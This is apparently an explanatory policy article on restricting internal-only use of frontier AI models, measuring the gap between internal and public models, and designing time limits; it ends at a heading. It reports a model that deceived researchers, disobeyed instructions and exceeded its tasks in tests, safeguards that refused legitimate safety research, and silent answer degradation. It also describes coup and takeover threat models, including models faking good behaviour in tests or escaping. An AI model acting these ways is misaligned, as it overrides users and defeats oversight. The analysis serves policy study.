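# Limiting internal-only use of frontier AI models and guaranteeing wider access

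## The gap between what developers use and what others can use

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models, and their employees generally use each new one for weeks or months before outsiders can. Some models are never released to the public. Since 2025, researchers and policy writers have proposed rules to narrow this gap. Some would limit how long a developer may keep a model to itself, or require it to get a licence for internal use. Others would guarantee access to rivals, researchers, governments or the public. Most of these proposals come from recent essays and have not been tried as law.

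### From training to general availability

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer. Once the weights exist, the developer can use the model internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines this internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization".

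Staff spend part of the internal period on safety tests and refinement. They also use the model themselves, mainly to write software, and increasingly for the research and engineering that produces better AI models (AI R&D automation). AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) gives the example of Google, where AI was already generating over a quarter of new code and engineers had a coding assistant, trained on the company's own data, that customers could not buy. It also explains that a company whose model speeds up research has little commercial reason to sell the same help to its competitors.

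A developer that wants outside users may begin with a limited release, which gives access only to selected partners. General availability may follow. Customers then usually get API access, which lets them send requests to the developer's servers without receiving the model's weights. Safeguards (refusal training, filters and monitoring) also limit what they can do with the model. The discussion under *Model access for third-parties*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, includes a rough test of whether a model is generally available, which is whether PauseAI UK, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, could buy access to it.

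A model's release can stop at any stage. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and had still not released it to the public four months later, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 essay from the forecasting group AI Futures. Selected technology partners could use it through a programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of enterprise customers after a request from the Trump administration, according to press reports quoted in *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*.

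The International AI Safety Report, which Stix and colleagues draw on for their definition, counts release to private customers as external deployment. Under that definition, a law that required only "external deployment" would let a developer comply by signing up one favoured partner. The AI Futures essay offers the guess that a limited release misses most of the benefits of a public one.

The internal-public gap is the difference in capability, at one moment, between the best model a developer uses itself and the best one the public can use. Access parity means that a named outside group can use models about as capable as those the developer's staff use. The LessWrong post argues for parity for safety researchers, auditors, forecasters, academic laboratories and others "trying to make the future go well". It deliberately leaves out the public, trailing AI companies and, for the most part,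 governments. A rule could therefore give all those researchers parity without narrowing the internal-public gap.

### Five sources of unequal access

The LessWrong post lists five ways insiders can end up with better AI than outsiders, in descending order of how much its author expects each to matter.

Non-release comes at the top, meaning that the developer never offers its best model outside the company, or offers it only to partners such as the military or hardware suppliers. The author thought it more likely than not that companies would withhold AI systems able to outperform human AI researchers until they had built far more capable ones. That was a guess about systems that did not exist when the post appeared, but the author also correctly observed that the public could not buy the most powerful models at any price in late June 2026.

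Deployment lag is the milder case, in which the model is still released, but later. Before Mythos, using the second-best model for a few weeks hardly hindered anyone. The worry is that the same lag could matter more if progress speeds up. If U(T) is the uplift at time T, meaning the factor by which the best internal model multiplies a researcher's output, then outsiders who are δ weeks behind have only U(T−δ), and their handicap is the ratio U(T)/U(T−δ). This ratio stays constant if uplift grows exponentially, but it rises if uplift grows faster than that, even if the lag in weeks stays the same.

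The post illustrates this with figures from an AI Futures forecasting model. In the forecast for February 2029, insiders doing software research have an uplift of 84, while people using an AI model three months older have an uplift of 9, a ratio of about nine. By May 2029 the figures are 1,700 and 84, a ratio of about twenty. These numbers are unsuitable for a regulation because they depend on a forecast of explosive progress, and the author expects them to overstate the gap, since outsiders will mostly do work that AI speeds up less than software research. But the algebra is sound, and it shows that a fixed deadline in days could permit a growing gap in capability.

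The post is less concerned about safeguards. Its author had not heard external safety researchers complain that refusals were blocking their work, but several then did so in the comments. One said that cyber safeguards had become "a huge issue" for research on controlling untrustworthy models. A staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, wrote that being permanently subject to the safeguards on Claude Fable, a model Anthropic had offered to the public, would badly damage METR's ability to measure AI R&D. Another user reported running about two million tokens (the units of text developers use to measure usage) of interpretability work through Fable without trouble. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that the post ranked safeguards too low.

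*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) describes an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade answers when users appeared to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its own to make. Silent degradation also creates a practical problem for anyone drafting an access rule, because it is less visible than a refusal and a user who gets a worse answer cannot easily show that the rule was broken. One LessWrong commenter had stopped using Fable for some research for fear of getting silently degraded answers.

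Even when a developer sells a model to everyone, high prices or rate limits can keep outsiders from using it as much as the developer's staff do. The post predicts that prices will rise as models use more chips, but expresses optimism that philanthropists could pay if developers charged no markup. The problem is harder for start-ups. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* points out that they often rent models from companies that sell rival applications. Anthropic, for example, supplies Claude to makers of coding tools and also sells Claude Code. *AI Neutrality* (2026) proposes a mandate that would forbid providers to discriminate unreasonably in price, speed or quality among similarly situated users, and would count the provider's own uses in the comparison.

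The last part of the gap is elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model. Insiders can fine-tune it (train it further on a particular task) or build software around it that lets it use tools and work in stages. The author expects this to matter little, reasoning that a model tuned for internal research will also be good at most outside research. That may be true for people who want the model to do work for them, but a commenter argued that people who study the model itself need different things, such as fine-tuning and a view of its internal workings, and that their access matters about as much.

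### The argument from exclusive access

Most of these complaints concern fairness or lost research. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (Forethought, April 2025), raises a graver one. It argues that advanced AI could let a very small group seize control of a state, even an established democracy, and gain power that existing checks could not contain. One of its three risk factors is exclusive access to AI that is superhuman at strategy, cyber offence, weapons research and similar work. The other two are AI workforces loyal to a single leader and AI systems with hidden loyalties.

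The argument first requires AI to surpass top human experts in the fields that help someone take power. Forethought acknowledges that this was well beyond the systems available when it wrote. The starting point is therefore conjecture, but it became less remote in cybersecurity a year later, when Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of what it could do in that field.

Next, few developers remain at the frontier. There was some evidence for this by April 2025, when only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led on GPQA Diamond, a hard test of scientific knowledge, and training costs were rising fast. Forethought also forecasts that a company whose AI automates AI research could pull away from the rest, and that a government might merge the leading projects into one.

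These few developers then keep their strongest capabilities to themselves, either for safety reasons or because they release them late. Such delays do occur, but they give developers an enormous advantage only if the predicted acceleration happens, so this step is uncertain for the same reason as the previous one.

Access could also narrow inside the company. In 2025 many employees could use frontier models with few safeguards because the company needed those employees. If AI systems replace them, only a handful of executives might have access, and a chief executive could demand to work unmonitored. This group could also hide what its models can do, since no rule in 2025 required developers to publicly disclose the capabilities of their internal models. Executives would have a plausible motive for acting this way, but this is conjecture, and there is no known case of it.

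Finally, the group uses its advantage. It might hack military AI systems, secretly build weapons in automated factories, or outmanoeuvre its opponents in ordinary politics. This is the weakest step in the argument, as Davidson has acknowledged. On AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the interviewer asked whether exclusive access would be enough for a head of state to seize power, a case Davidson considered better grounded in history. He called it "a lot less clear" than the route through loyal military AI. He thought the obvious way to use exclusive access would be to get loyal systems installed in the army and the civil service. The case for a coup without such systems depends on far stronger claims about superintelligence. He also described coups by companies as more speculative because they lack precedent, though he noted that companies would have exclusive access by default.

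The argument is useful to a rule-maker because it explains why everybody else might not be able to stop the plot with their own AI, which would be less capable. If they had comparable AI, they might stop it. Wider access would directly reduce that gap, whichever route to power turns out to be feasible. How much cost and risk a society should accept for wider access still depends on how likely the last step is, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

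### Access is not disclosure

Access rules let outsiders use a developer's models, whereas disclosure rules only make the developer tell them what it has. *The Deferral Trap* recounts that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card (a document describing a model's abilities and risks) for Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. A hospital's security team could read the whole card but could not use the model on the hospital's own software unless Anthropic had chosen the hospital as a partner.

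Several well-known proposals about internal deployment are disclosure rules. Stix and colleagues recommend "targeted transparency", under which developers would give cleared staff and relevant government agencies a system card before internal use begins. AI Frontiers proposes that the US government require information about the most capable internal systems and the security around them. Such rules do not themselves give anyone access to a model, but they can support an access rule, since a regulator cannot enforce parity with a model it doesn't know exists.

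A disclosure rule can widen the gap. California's SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a transparency report before they publicly deploy a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The AI Futures essay argues that duties tied to public release can delay that release while the developer's staff keep using the model. Its author is "far from confident" that such laws do net harm. Whether or not they do, the event that triggers a duty matters as much as what the duty requires.

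Forethought treats transparency and shared access as separate remedies. It would give the public strategic ability where possible. Cyber capability would go first to those who secure critical systems, and AI research capability to employees and auditors. It would restrict military capability to a small group, with several government bodies overseeing it.

Frontier developers can also widen access without sharing their frontier models. *Position* (2025) proposes that they release small "analog" models, on the theory that safety methods discovered in a small model also work in its much larger relative. Every kind of outside access raises security questions, so RUSI (2026), the British defence think tank, worked with 39 experts on a matrix that maps types of evaluator access to their risks.

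The table lists the main remedies and includes disclosure for contrast. Only the disclosure row describes duties that statutes already impose. The others are proposals, or would turn voluntary arrangements into obligations.

| Remedy | Who gains access | To what | When | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit on internal-only use | The public | The model through an API, with safeguards | Before internal research use, or by a deadline after it starts | Misuse, and faster AI research by rivals |
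| Licence for internal use | Nobody, unless the licence says so | Whatever the licence specifies | Before internal use | Slow approvals could delay release too |
| Neutral terms for customers and rivals | Firms that build on the model | The price, speed and quality the provider gives itself | Once the model is on sale | Rivals can copy abilities by training on its outputs (distillation) |
| Researcher and evaluator access | Named outside groups | The best internal model, with fewer safeguards where needed | At or near the same time as staff | Leaks, theft and misuse |
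| Government access | Officials and legislators | Capabilities too dangerous for the public | Before or instead of public release | It may strengthen whoever holds office |
| Small analog models | Anyone | A small, open relative of the frontier model | On the mandate's timetable | Findings may not carry over to the large model |
| Disclosure only | Nobody | Information about the model | Before internal use or before public release | Outsiders still cannot use it |

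## How to measure the gap

Several of these remedies need a measure of how far behind outsiders are. The simplest measure is the number of days between a model's first internal use and its release. One can also compare what the internal and public models can do, or estimate how much the internal model speeds up the developer's research. For Anthropic's models in 2026, these methods gave quite different results.

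### Calendar time

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives an unusually full timeline. Employees got the first early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour internal review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, 42 days later, and let selected partners use it only for cybersecurity. Its stated reason was that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own. Anthropic notes that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, did not require this restriction.

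The public got a comparable model on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 explains that the two models have the same weights but different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners. Counting from 24 February, the public waited 105 days for Fable 5. But Fable 5 is a successor to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had still not put on general sale. On 9 June, Anthropic would therefore have been in breach of a law that required the release of each model, but not of one that required a public model of equal capability, at least outside the fields that Fable's safeguards block. US export controls on Fable complicate even the 9 June date.

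OpenAI also withheld some capabilities from most users when it released GPT-6 Astra. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the roll-out began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations, and that paying ChatGPT users and API customers would follow within days. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The gap therefore closed for most users in early September but stayed open for security teams outside that group.

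OpenAI then withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company dropped an October launch because the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI gave a milder public explanation, saying the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, about seven weeks after the cancellation. Customers saw only a skipped version number and couldn't tell how long employees had been using GPT-6.1, or whether that use stopped when the launch was cancelled.

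Earlier gaps are harder to date. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launching it in March 2023. Delaney and colleagues say the internal period has since become shorter, and cite the three weeks of outside safety testing of GPT-5. That comparison is shaky, because the testing shows only that GPT-5 had existed for at least three weeks. They concede in a footnote that internal testing may have lasted longer.

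Testing windows still give a useful minimum for the gap. *AI Frontiers* had no dates for the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard on a leading mathematics contest in 2025, only the expectation that it would stay unreleased for months. For other models, *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists when outside testers got access. Its compiler used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and spot-checked the results, so readers should check the original document before relying on a date. The table counts from the earliest date each entry supports.

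| Model and release | Earliest evidence | Minimum time before public release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | OpenAI's account of internal use and testing | About 6 months |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside testers started in early March | About 2.5 months |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR got access on 3 September | 9 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR got a first version on 10 July | 28 days |
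| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute started on 13 November | 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research got a first version on 24 January | 12 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's date for first internal use | 42 days to partners, no general release |

The short entries mostly reflect how late the developers brought in the testers. They don't show that Anthropic's employees had Opus 4.6 for only twelve days, and the column isn't evidence of a trend.

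### Capability

A gap of 105 days could matter a little or a lot, depending on how much more the newer model can do. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its next-best model was Claude Opus 4.6. On CyberGym, a test in which models reproduce known flaws in real open-source software, Mythos Preview scored 0.83, compared with 0.67 for Opus 4.6. In an outside test of AI research, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights from an unpublished project, and Opus 4.6 rediscovered two.

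Anthropic combines many test results into one number using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale created by the research group Epoch AI. The method estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare models that took different tests. Mythos Preview scored 158.91 and Mythos 5 scored 161.29.

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had a still better model, which it called Model 2 and had no plans to release. Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) wrongly treated Mythos 5 as the company's top public model. Mythos 5 was also unreleased, and the closest model customers could use was Fable 5. 新智元's news report *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026) gives Model 2 a score of 162.79, 1.5 points above Mythos 5, but took that score from an online commentator. The score also falls within Anthropic's 95% confidence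 interval for Mythos 5 (157.32 to 165.39), so it is weak evidence that Model 2 is better overall. The report describes Model 2 as stronger in some fields and weaker in others.

Other accounts suggest a much wider gap. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* relays Axios's finding that the unreleased models were reportedly far more capable than the public ones, and Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* adds that some insiders were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The sources are unnamed, and neither article gives a score. The articles may also describe later models than Model 2, since Anthropic's August report covered risks only up to 15 July, so the narrower and wider accounts could both be right.

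An index like Anthropic's would be awkward to write into law. It includes private tests that outsiders can't run, and it has few tests hard enough to place the newest models precisely. Anthropic also refits the whole scale when it adds models, which shifts the old scores slightly. The gap between two models could therefore cross a legal threshold of, say, three points without either model changing.

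The gap also varies by field, which a single score doesn't show. Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5 until its safeguards detect a restricted subject. In Anthropic's apps, the request then goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. On 9 June, someone writing ordinary business software had almost the same capability available as a Mythos 5 user, while someone looking for security flaws got answers from Opus 4.8. The safeguards also cover some work on frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. A rule meant to prevent a developer from getting far ahead in AI research would have to measure the gap in that field, because general scores understate it.

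The gap also depends on whose public models count. If the comparison is with the best public model from any company, a rival's release can shrink a developer's gap even when the developer releases nothing. That benefits the public, but it makes the measure a poor test of whether the developer has done its duty.

### Research speed

The case for limiting internal use rests largely on AI speeding up AI research, so it would be natural to measure that speedup directly. Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than they would be with no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about four times. Anthropic estimated that this gain less than doubled the pace of AI progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It thought the productivity gain would have to be about ten times larger to double the pace this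 way.

Those figures allow a rough estimate if we assume that the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of productivity. If a 40-fold gain in productivity doubles the pace, the exponent is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain raises the pace by a factor of about 1.3. Anthropic did not publish the 1.3 figure, and the fixed power is only a convenient assumption. But the calculation shows how a company's staff could be four times as productive while its progress is much less than four times as fast.

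Because outsiders already had Opus 4.6, the gap should be measured by comparing a researcher using the internal model with the same researcher using the best public one. Neither of the numbers above measures this. In June Anthropic said that it couldn't be fully open about its measures of research speed for competitive reasons, though it had published some of them, so a regulator would probably have to ask for the rest. Delaney and colleagues list several measures that developers could report, including the share of engineering tasks in the company's own codebase that a model can complete, the computing power spent on experiments that AI designed, and controlled comparisons of people working with and without AI. Anthropic already has a similar measure. According to 新智元, Model 2 succeeded on 62.8% of a set of the company's real research tasks, eight points more than Mythos Preview, while human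 researchers managed 85%.

### What a month is worth

Since capability and research speed are hard to measure, rule-makers will be tempted to set the limit in days or months. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) describes a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a waiting period, at first 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a new model to build a better one. Patel, a podcaster, wants the developer to offer the model to the public for at least 90 days before using it that way.

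A given lag leaves a larger gap when progress is faster. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. If the horizon doubles every D days, a lag of L days leaves outsiders behind by a factor of 2^(L/D). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gave a doubling time of four months, at which a three-month lag is a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave doubling times of 89 days for the period since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019.

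| Doubling time | 60-day lag | Three-month lag | Six-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 4 months | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 89 days | 1.6 | 2.0 | 4.1 |

If insiders had a model with a 16-hour horizon, outsiders three months behind would have a model with a horizon of about 12 hours at the slowest of these rates and 8 hours at the fastest. A rule-maker who wanted to keep the insiders' horizon at 1.5 times the outsiders' could allow a lag of 115 days at the slowest rate but only 52 at the fastest. Estimates of the rate also go out of date quickly. In August 2025 AI Frontiers was still using METR's figure of about seven months per doubling.

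METR's time horizons can't simply replace calendar time as a measure of the gap. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it had already estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview. The doubling times come largely from weaker models, so applying them to the newest ones is extrapolation. Doubling a model's time horizon also doesn't make it twice as useful.

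All these factors are based on a steady pace of progress. The LessWrong post's figures for software research uplift come from a table in the AI Futures forecast. The full table shows how lags of three and six months compare if progress accelerates.

| Forecast date | No lag | Three-month lag | Six-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | 2 (marked uncertain) | 1.5 (marked uncertain) |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 |
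| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 |

In June 2028, insiders' forecast uplift is only 1.4 times that of outsiders who are three months behind. With a six-month lag, the ratio is about 1.9 in June 2028 and about 190 by May 2029. The forecast uplift doubles roughly every three weeks between February and May 2029, so even a 30-day limit on internal-only use would leave outsiders far behind.

These are still forecasts, and the post's author expects them to overstate the gap. The 2.8 in the first row is lower than the fourfold gain that Anthropic's employees reported two years earlier, which suggests that the two figures measure different things. A law that refers to "uplift" would need to define it much more precisely.

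### What outsiders cannot observe

Even the calendar measure needs a starting date, which may be hard to determine. Training produces a series of saved versions, or checkpoints, and Anthropic's date of 24 February is when it first opened an early version to widespread internal use. The company also keeps a "helpful only" version without safeguards. Delaney and colleagues point out that internal models change quickly through short-lived variants, and that many small changes can add up to a notably riskier system. An outsider who sees only the finished product can't tell which versions employees were using, or when one became good enough to matter.

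*Beware delaying public deployment* notes that a developer might restrict a model to a silo within the company, so some employees may not know about it either. If a dozen researchers use a model to design its successor, most of their colleagues may never see the model, but this use could widen the gap the most. A rule that measures the gap from the date of company-wide access would miss it.

Outsiders also depend on the developer to disclose when internal use began. Anthropic's February risk report covered models only up to Opus 4.6, and the public learned the date for Mythos Preview only from its system card, published six weeks after internal use began. Regular reporting may not solve this. California's SB 53 sets a default of one report on internal risks every three months, and a 42-day period of internal use can begin and end between two reports. Delaney and colleagues recommend a full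 update within 14 days when a new model seriously undermines the developer's earlier safety case. On that timetable, a regulator would have heard about Mythos Preview by about 10 March, four weeks before the public did.

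## How to set a time limit on internal-only use

A time limit can be a cap or a waiting period. A cap sets the longest time a developer may use a model without offering it to the public. A waiting period sets the shortest time before the developer may use a new model to build a better one. Caps push developers to release models, whereas a developer could obey a waiting period and never release anything. Several proposals combine the two by requiring public release before research use. None of them is law. The closest thing to a working example is a 14-day wait that Anthropic imposed on itself in November 2026.

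### The case for a small gap

The AI Futures essay *Beware delaying public deployment* bases its case on a loop. A developer uses a model internally for AI research, which produces a more capable successor. The developer releases the successor, which seizes power if it can and wants to. If it doesn't seize power, the developer uses it internally and the loop starts again.

The essay argues that testing each model before release and holding back any that fail would come too late to prevent the disaster in this story, even though the disaster follows a public release. By then the internal model has shaped its successor's goals, and a successor capable of takeover might fake good behaviour in tests, outmanoeuvre the officials deciding on its release, or escape. Competition would also push the company to release such a useful model.

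Delaying public release gives the public less time to understand what AI can do, limits frontier capabilities to fewer people, and leaves outside safety researchers with worse tools. The essay therefore tentatively recommends against delaying release without also slowing development and internal use. It goes further in a footnote, saying that companies should release models that are nearly or fully able to automate AI R&D before using them for that work.

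The essay concedes that internal use may help a developer judge whether a model has good intentions, but favors trying the model first in lower-stakes settings. It calls the acceleration of AI research "plausibly the biggest downside" of release, since rivals could use the model in their own research or train on its outputs. Its guess is that the benefits of release are larger. Risks from misuse further complicate the comparison.

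The strength of the argument depends on how much of the research AI does by itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND paper (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), found that no disclosed system set its own research agenda or designed its own successors. An internal model has less influence over what comes next while people still make those choices. The evidence that progress is accelerating is better. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee, quotes METR's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. Critics replied that Anthropic had redacted much of the data and that its spending on computing power was growing even faster.

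### Release before research

Similar proposals appeared in late 2026. On 24 November, Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* proposed that developers use only publicly released models for internal R&D. Six days later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) included speed limits on self-improving AI among five principles for legislation. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes Amodei describing his proposed 60-to-90-day wait as a "control rod" for the automation loop. Amodei's proposal doesn't require public release, but Patel proposed adding that requirement two days later.

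An earlier proposal is harder to trace. On 2 November, Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, discussed proposals for three to nine months of public deployment before a developer uses a model for internal research, but didn't say who made them or link to any text. The AI Futures essay recommends the same order of events without giving a number of months, and Brinton and Patel both wrote later. A drafter should therefore treat the range as a reported idea, with no definition of research or release and no stated reason for choosing three months or nine.

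Lorica objects that public use may not reveal the risks of giving a model access to a company's research tools and training systems. Sarma and colleagues point out that research agents have insider-level access to a developer's most sensitive code, data and models, and that someone who compromised one could subtly influence later systems. An attacker would not have that opportunity with a model working on a customer's spreadsheet. Safeguards may also differ between internal and public use. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warn that developers have often not applied safeguards to internal use.

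Patel's version makes this problem worse because it would let public models refuse frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use them to get ahead during the wait. Ninety days of public use would then produce almost no evidence of how the model behaves when it does that research. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, found most of Patel's essay persuasive but doubted that a trouble-free public period would show that a model is safe for research. The period could still expose dishonesty and weak safeguards in ordinary work, and it would still slow the loop. Evidence about research use has to come from separate tests in a realistic research environment.

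### Which models to cover

A threshold in training compute, like the one in California's SB 53, is easy to state but doesn't distinguish minor variants from major advances. Anthropic's voluntary wait covers any newly trained model that advances the frontier, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If "the frontier" means the best model anywhere, a company in second place could use its unreleased models internally with no time limit. The time limit should instead cover any model that is clearly better than the developer's best public one, with a compute threshold to exclude small companies.

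A rule can also restrict only research use, so that staff could keep using an unreleased model for accounts or customer service. This would fit one of the criteria for intervention that Fist, Khan and colleagues set in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which is to target only development activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. But the rule would need a definition of research. Lorica asks whether it would include using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline, or letting an agent run experiments and select the best results.

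Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, so a narrow definition could miss most of the help it gives. Under a broad definition, the company could still use its released models and would lose only the unreleased models' improvement over them. Brinton calculates that Anthropic's internal models averaged about five points above its public ones on the company's capability index between late February and late September 2026, roughly twice the difference between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

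Anthropic exempts alignment, security and safety work from its own waiting period. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company decides for itself which work qualifies. An auditor can check what a model had access to more easily than why someone used it. A law could therefore bar unreleased models from the code and computing clusters that developers use for frontier training, and then grant exceptions to named safety projects one at a time.

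### What starts the clock

Developers use models before training ends, so a time limit that starts only then would not cover all internal use. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* quotes OpenAI's account of using early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to improve the training of later versions. A ban on using a model to build "its successor" might not cover this work either, because the early versions were helping to finish the same model.

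METR's chart of Anthropic's models, which Brinton reproduces, dates each model from when most employees could use it, leaving out earlier use by a small team. A stricter time limit would start when any employee first uses the model for anything other than safety testing. The developer would have to notify the regulator that day and keep access logs for an auditor. Otherwise the developer would be the only source for the start date. Tech Trenches sees the same weakness in Anthropic's delay of its next training run, where both the original date and the new one come only from the company.

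### How long it runs

*Model access for third-parties* predicts that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones. If that is right, a six-month cap would change little, while a 90-day cap would force many developers to act sooner. The limit also has to leave time for outside testing. The voluntary 30-day federal review described in R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (June 2026) would use up a third of a 90-day cap.

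Faster progress is a reason to shorten a cap, to stop the capability gap from growing, but to lengthen a waiting period, because people need more time to study models that are improving more quickly. Suppose a law had a 90-day cap and a wait that had grown to 120 days. The developer would have to release a model or stop using it before the wait ended, so the law would in effect require it to release a model before using it for research.

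A cap on each model's internal-only use also allows a permanent gap between internal and public models. Hyperdimensional suggested in February 2026 that automated research might produce noticeably better models every one or two months. If a developer finished a model every 30 days and released each one on day 90, the public would always be three models behind. To limit this gap, a legislature could let an agency shorten the cap, within statutory limits, as the pace of releases changes.

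### What stops the clock

If a 90-day cap had applied to Claude Mythos Preview from the start of its internal use on 24 February 2026, the cap would have expired on 25 May. Whether Anthropic complied would have depended on what the law accepted as an end to internal-only use.

| What the law accepts | What Anthropic did | Day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Published a system card on 7 April | 42 | In time |
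| Limited release | Gave access to Project Glasswing partners on 7 April | 42 | In time |
| General release of a model at least as capable | Released Fable 5 on 9 June | 105 | 15 days late |
| General release of the same model | Did not release Mythos Preview | None | In breach after 25 May |

Disclosure alone shouldn't satisfy the time limit, because a developer could then publish one document and keep the model to itself indefinitely. The Glasswing partner programme has a stronger case, since *The Deferral Trap* describes the programme's goal as letting defenders get ahead before less responsible actors had similar capabilities. But the AI Futures essay doesn't count Glasswing as public deployment. A time limit meant to narrow the gap between what developers and the public can use should keep running during a partner programme, although such a programme might be a good reason to grant an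 extension.

Fable 5 is harder to judge. It came too late in this example, but under a longer cap, or with a 15-day extension, someone would have to decide whether it was good enough, because its safeguards still kept some capabilities from security teams. Patel would accept it under his own rule, since he uses Mythos and Fable as an example of a matching pair. A law could allow safeguards in a published list of fields and require the public model to match the internal one in all others. It would also have to rule out nominal releases, such as a model offered at a price nobody can pay.

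The starting date also changes the result. If the cap had run from the announcement on 7 April, it would have expired on 6 July, and Fable 5 would have arrived 27 days before the deadline. US export controls also led to a period when Fable was unavailable. The law should say whether such a period counts toward the cap. Otherwise, the government could put a developer in breach by blocking a model's release.

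The research rules would have affected Anthropic much more. The dates below assume that training ended on 24 February and that Fable 5 counts as the public release of Mythos. The AI Futures footnote would give the same date as Brinton's rule only if Mythos was nearly able to automate AI R&D, which is doubtful.

| Rule | Earliest use of Mythos to build better models |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's voluntary 14 days | 10 March 2026 |
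| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | 25 April to 25 May 2026 |
| Brinton's public release first | 9 June 2026 |
| Patel's 90 days after public release | 7 September 2026 |
| Three to nine months after public release | 9 September 2026 to 9 March 2027 |

By late September, Anthropic had an internal model labeled Model 4 in METR's chart. Patel's rule would have disrupted the schedule that led to that model, while the 90-day cap would have made one release 15 days earlier.

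### Who grants extensions

According to Freedom Bunker, a qualified agency could extend the waiting period under Amodei's plan. That would restrict the developer for longer, whereas extending a cap on internal-only use would give the developer more time alone with the model. Companies would have good reason to ask for extensions to the cap, and Lorica doubts that a lab's own safety assessment would be sufficient.

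The law could reduce the incentive by suspending research use during any extension. A developer that needed three more weeks to build safeguards could still get the extra time, but couldn't use it to increase its lead. Safety testing and repairs would continue.

If an agency decides on extensions, its officials could favour one company, or keep a model from the public while the government uses it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan because the plan does much to align AI but nothing to align the officials who could shut it down. A maximum length, published reasons and automatic expiry when the agency doesn't answer would limit officials' discretion, but they wouldn't stop an agency from giving every developer the maximum.

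### What happens at expiry

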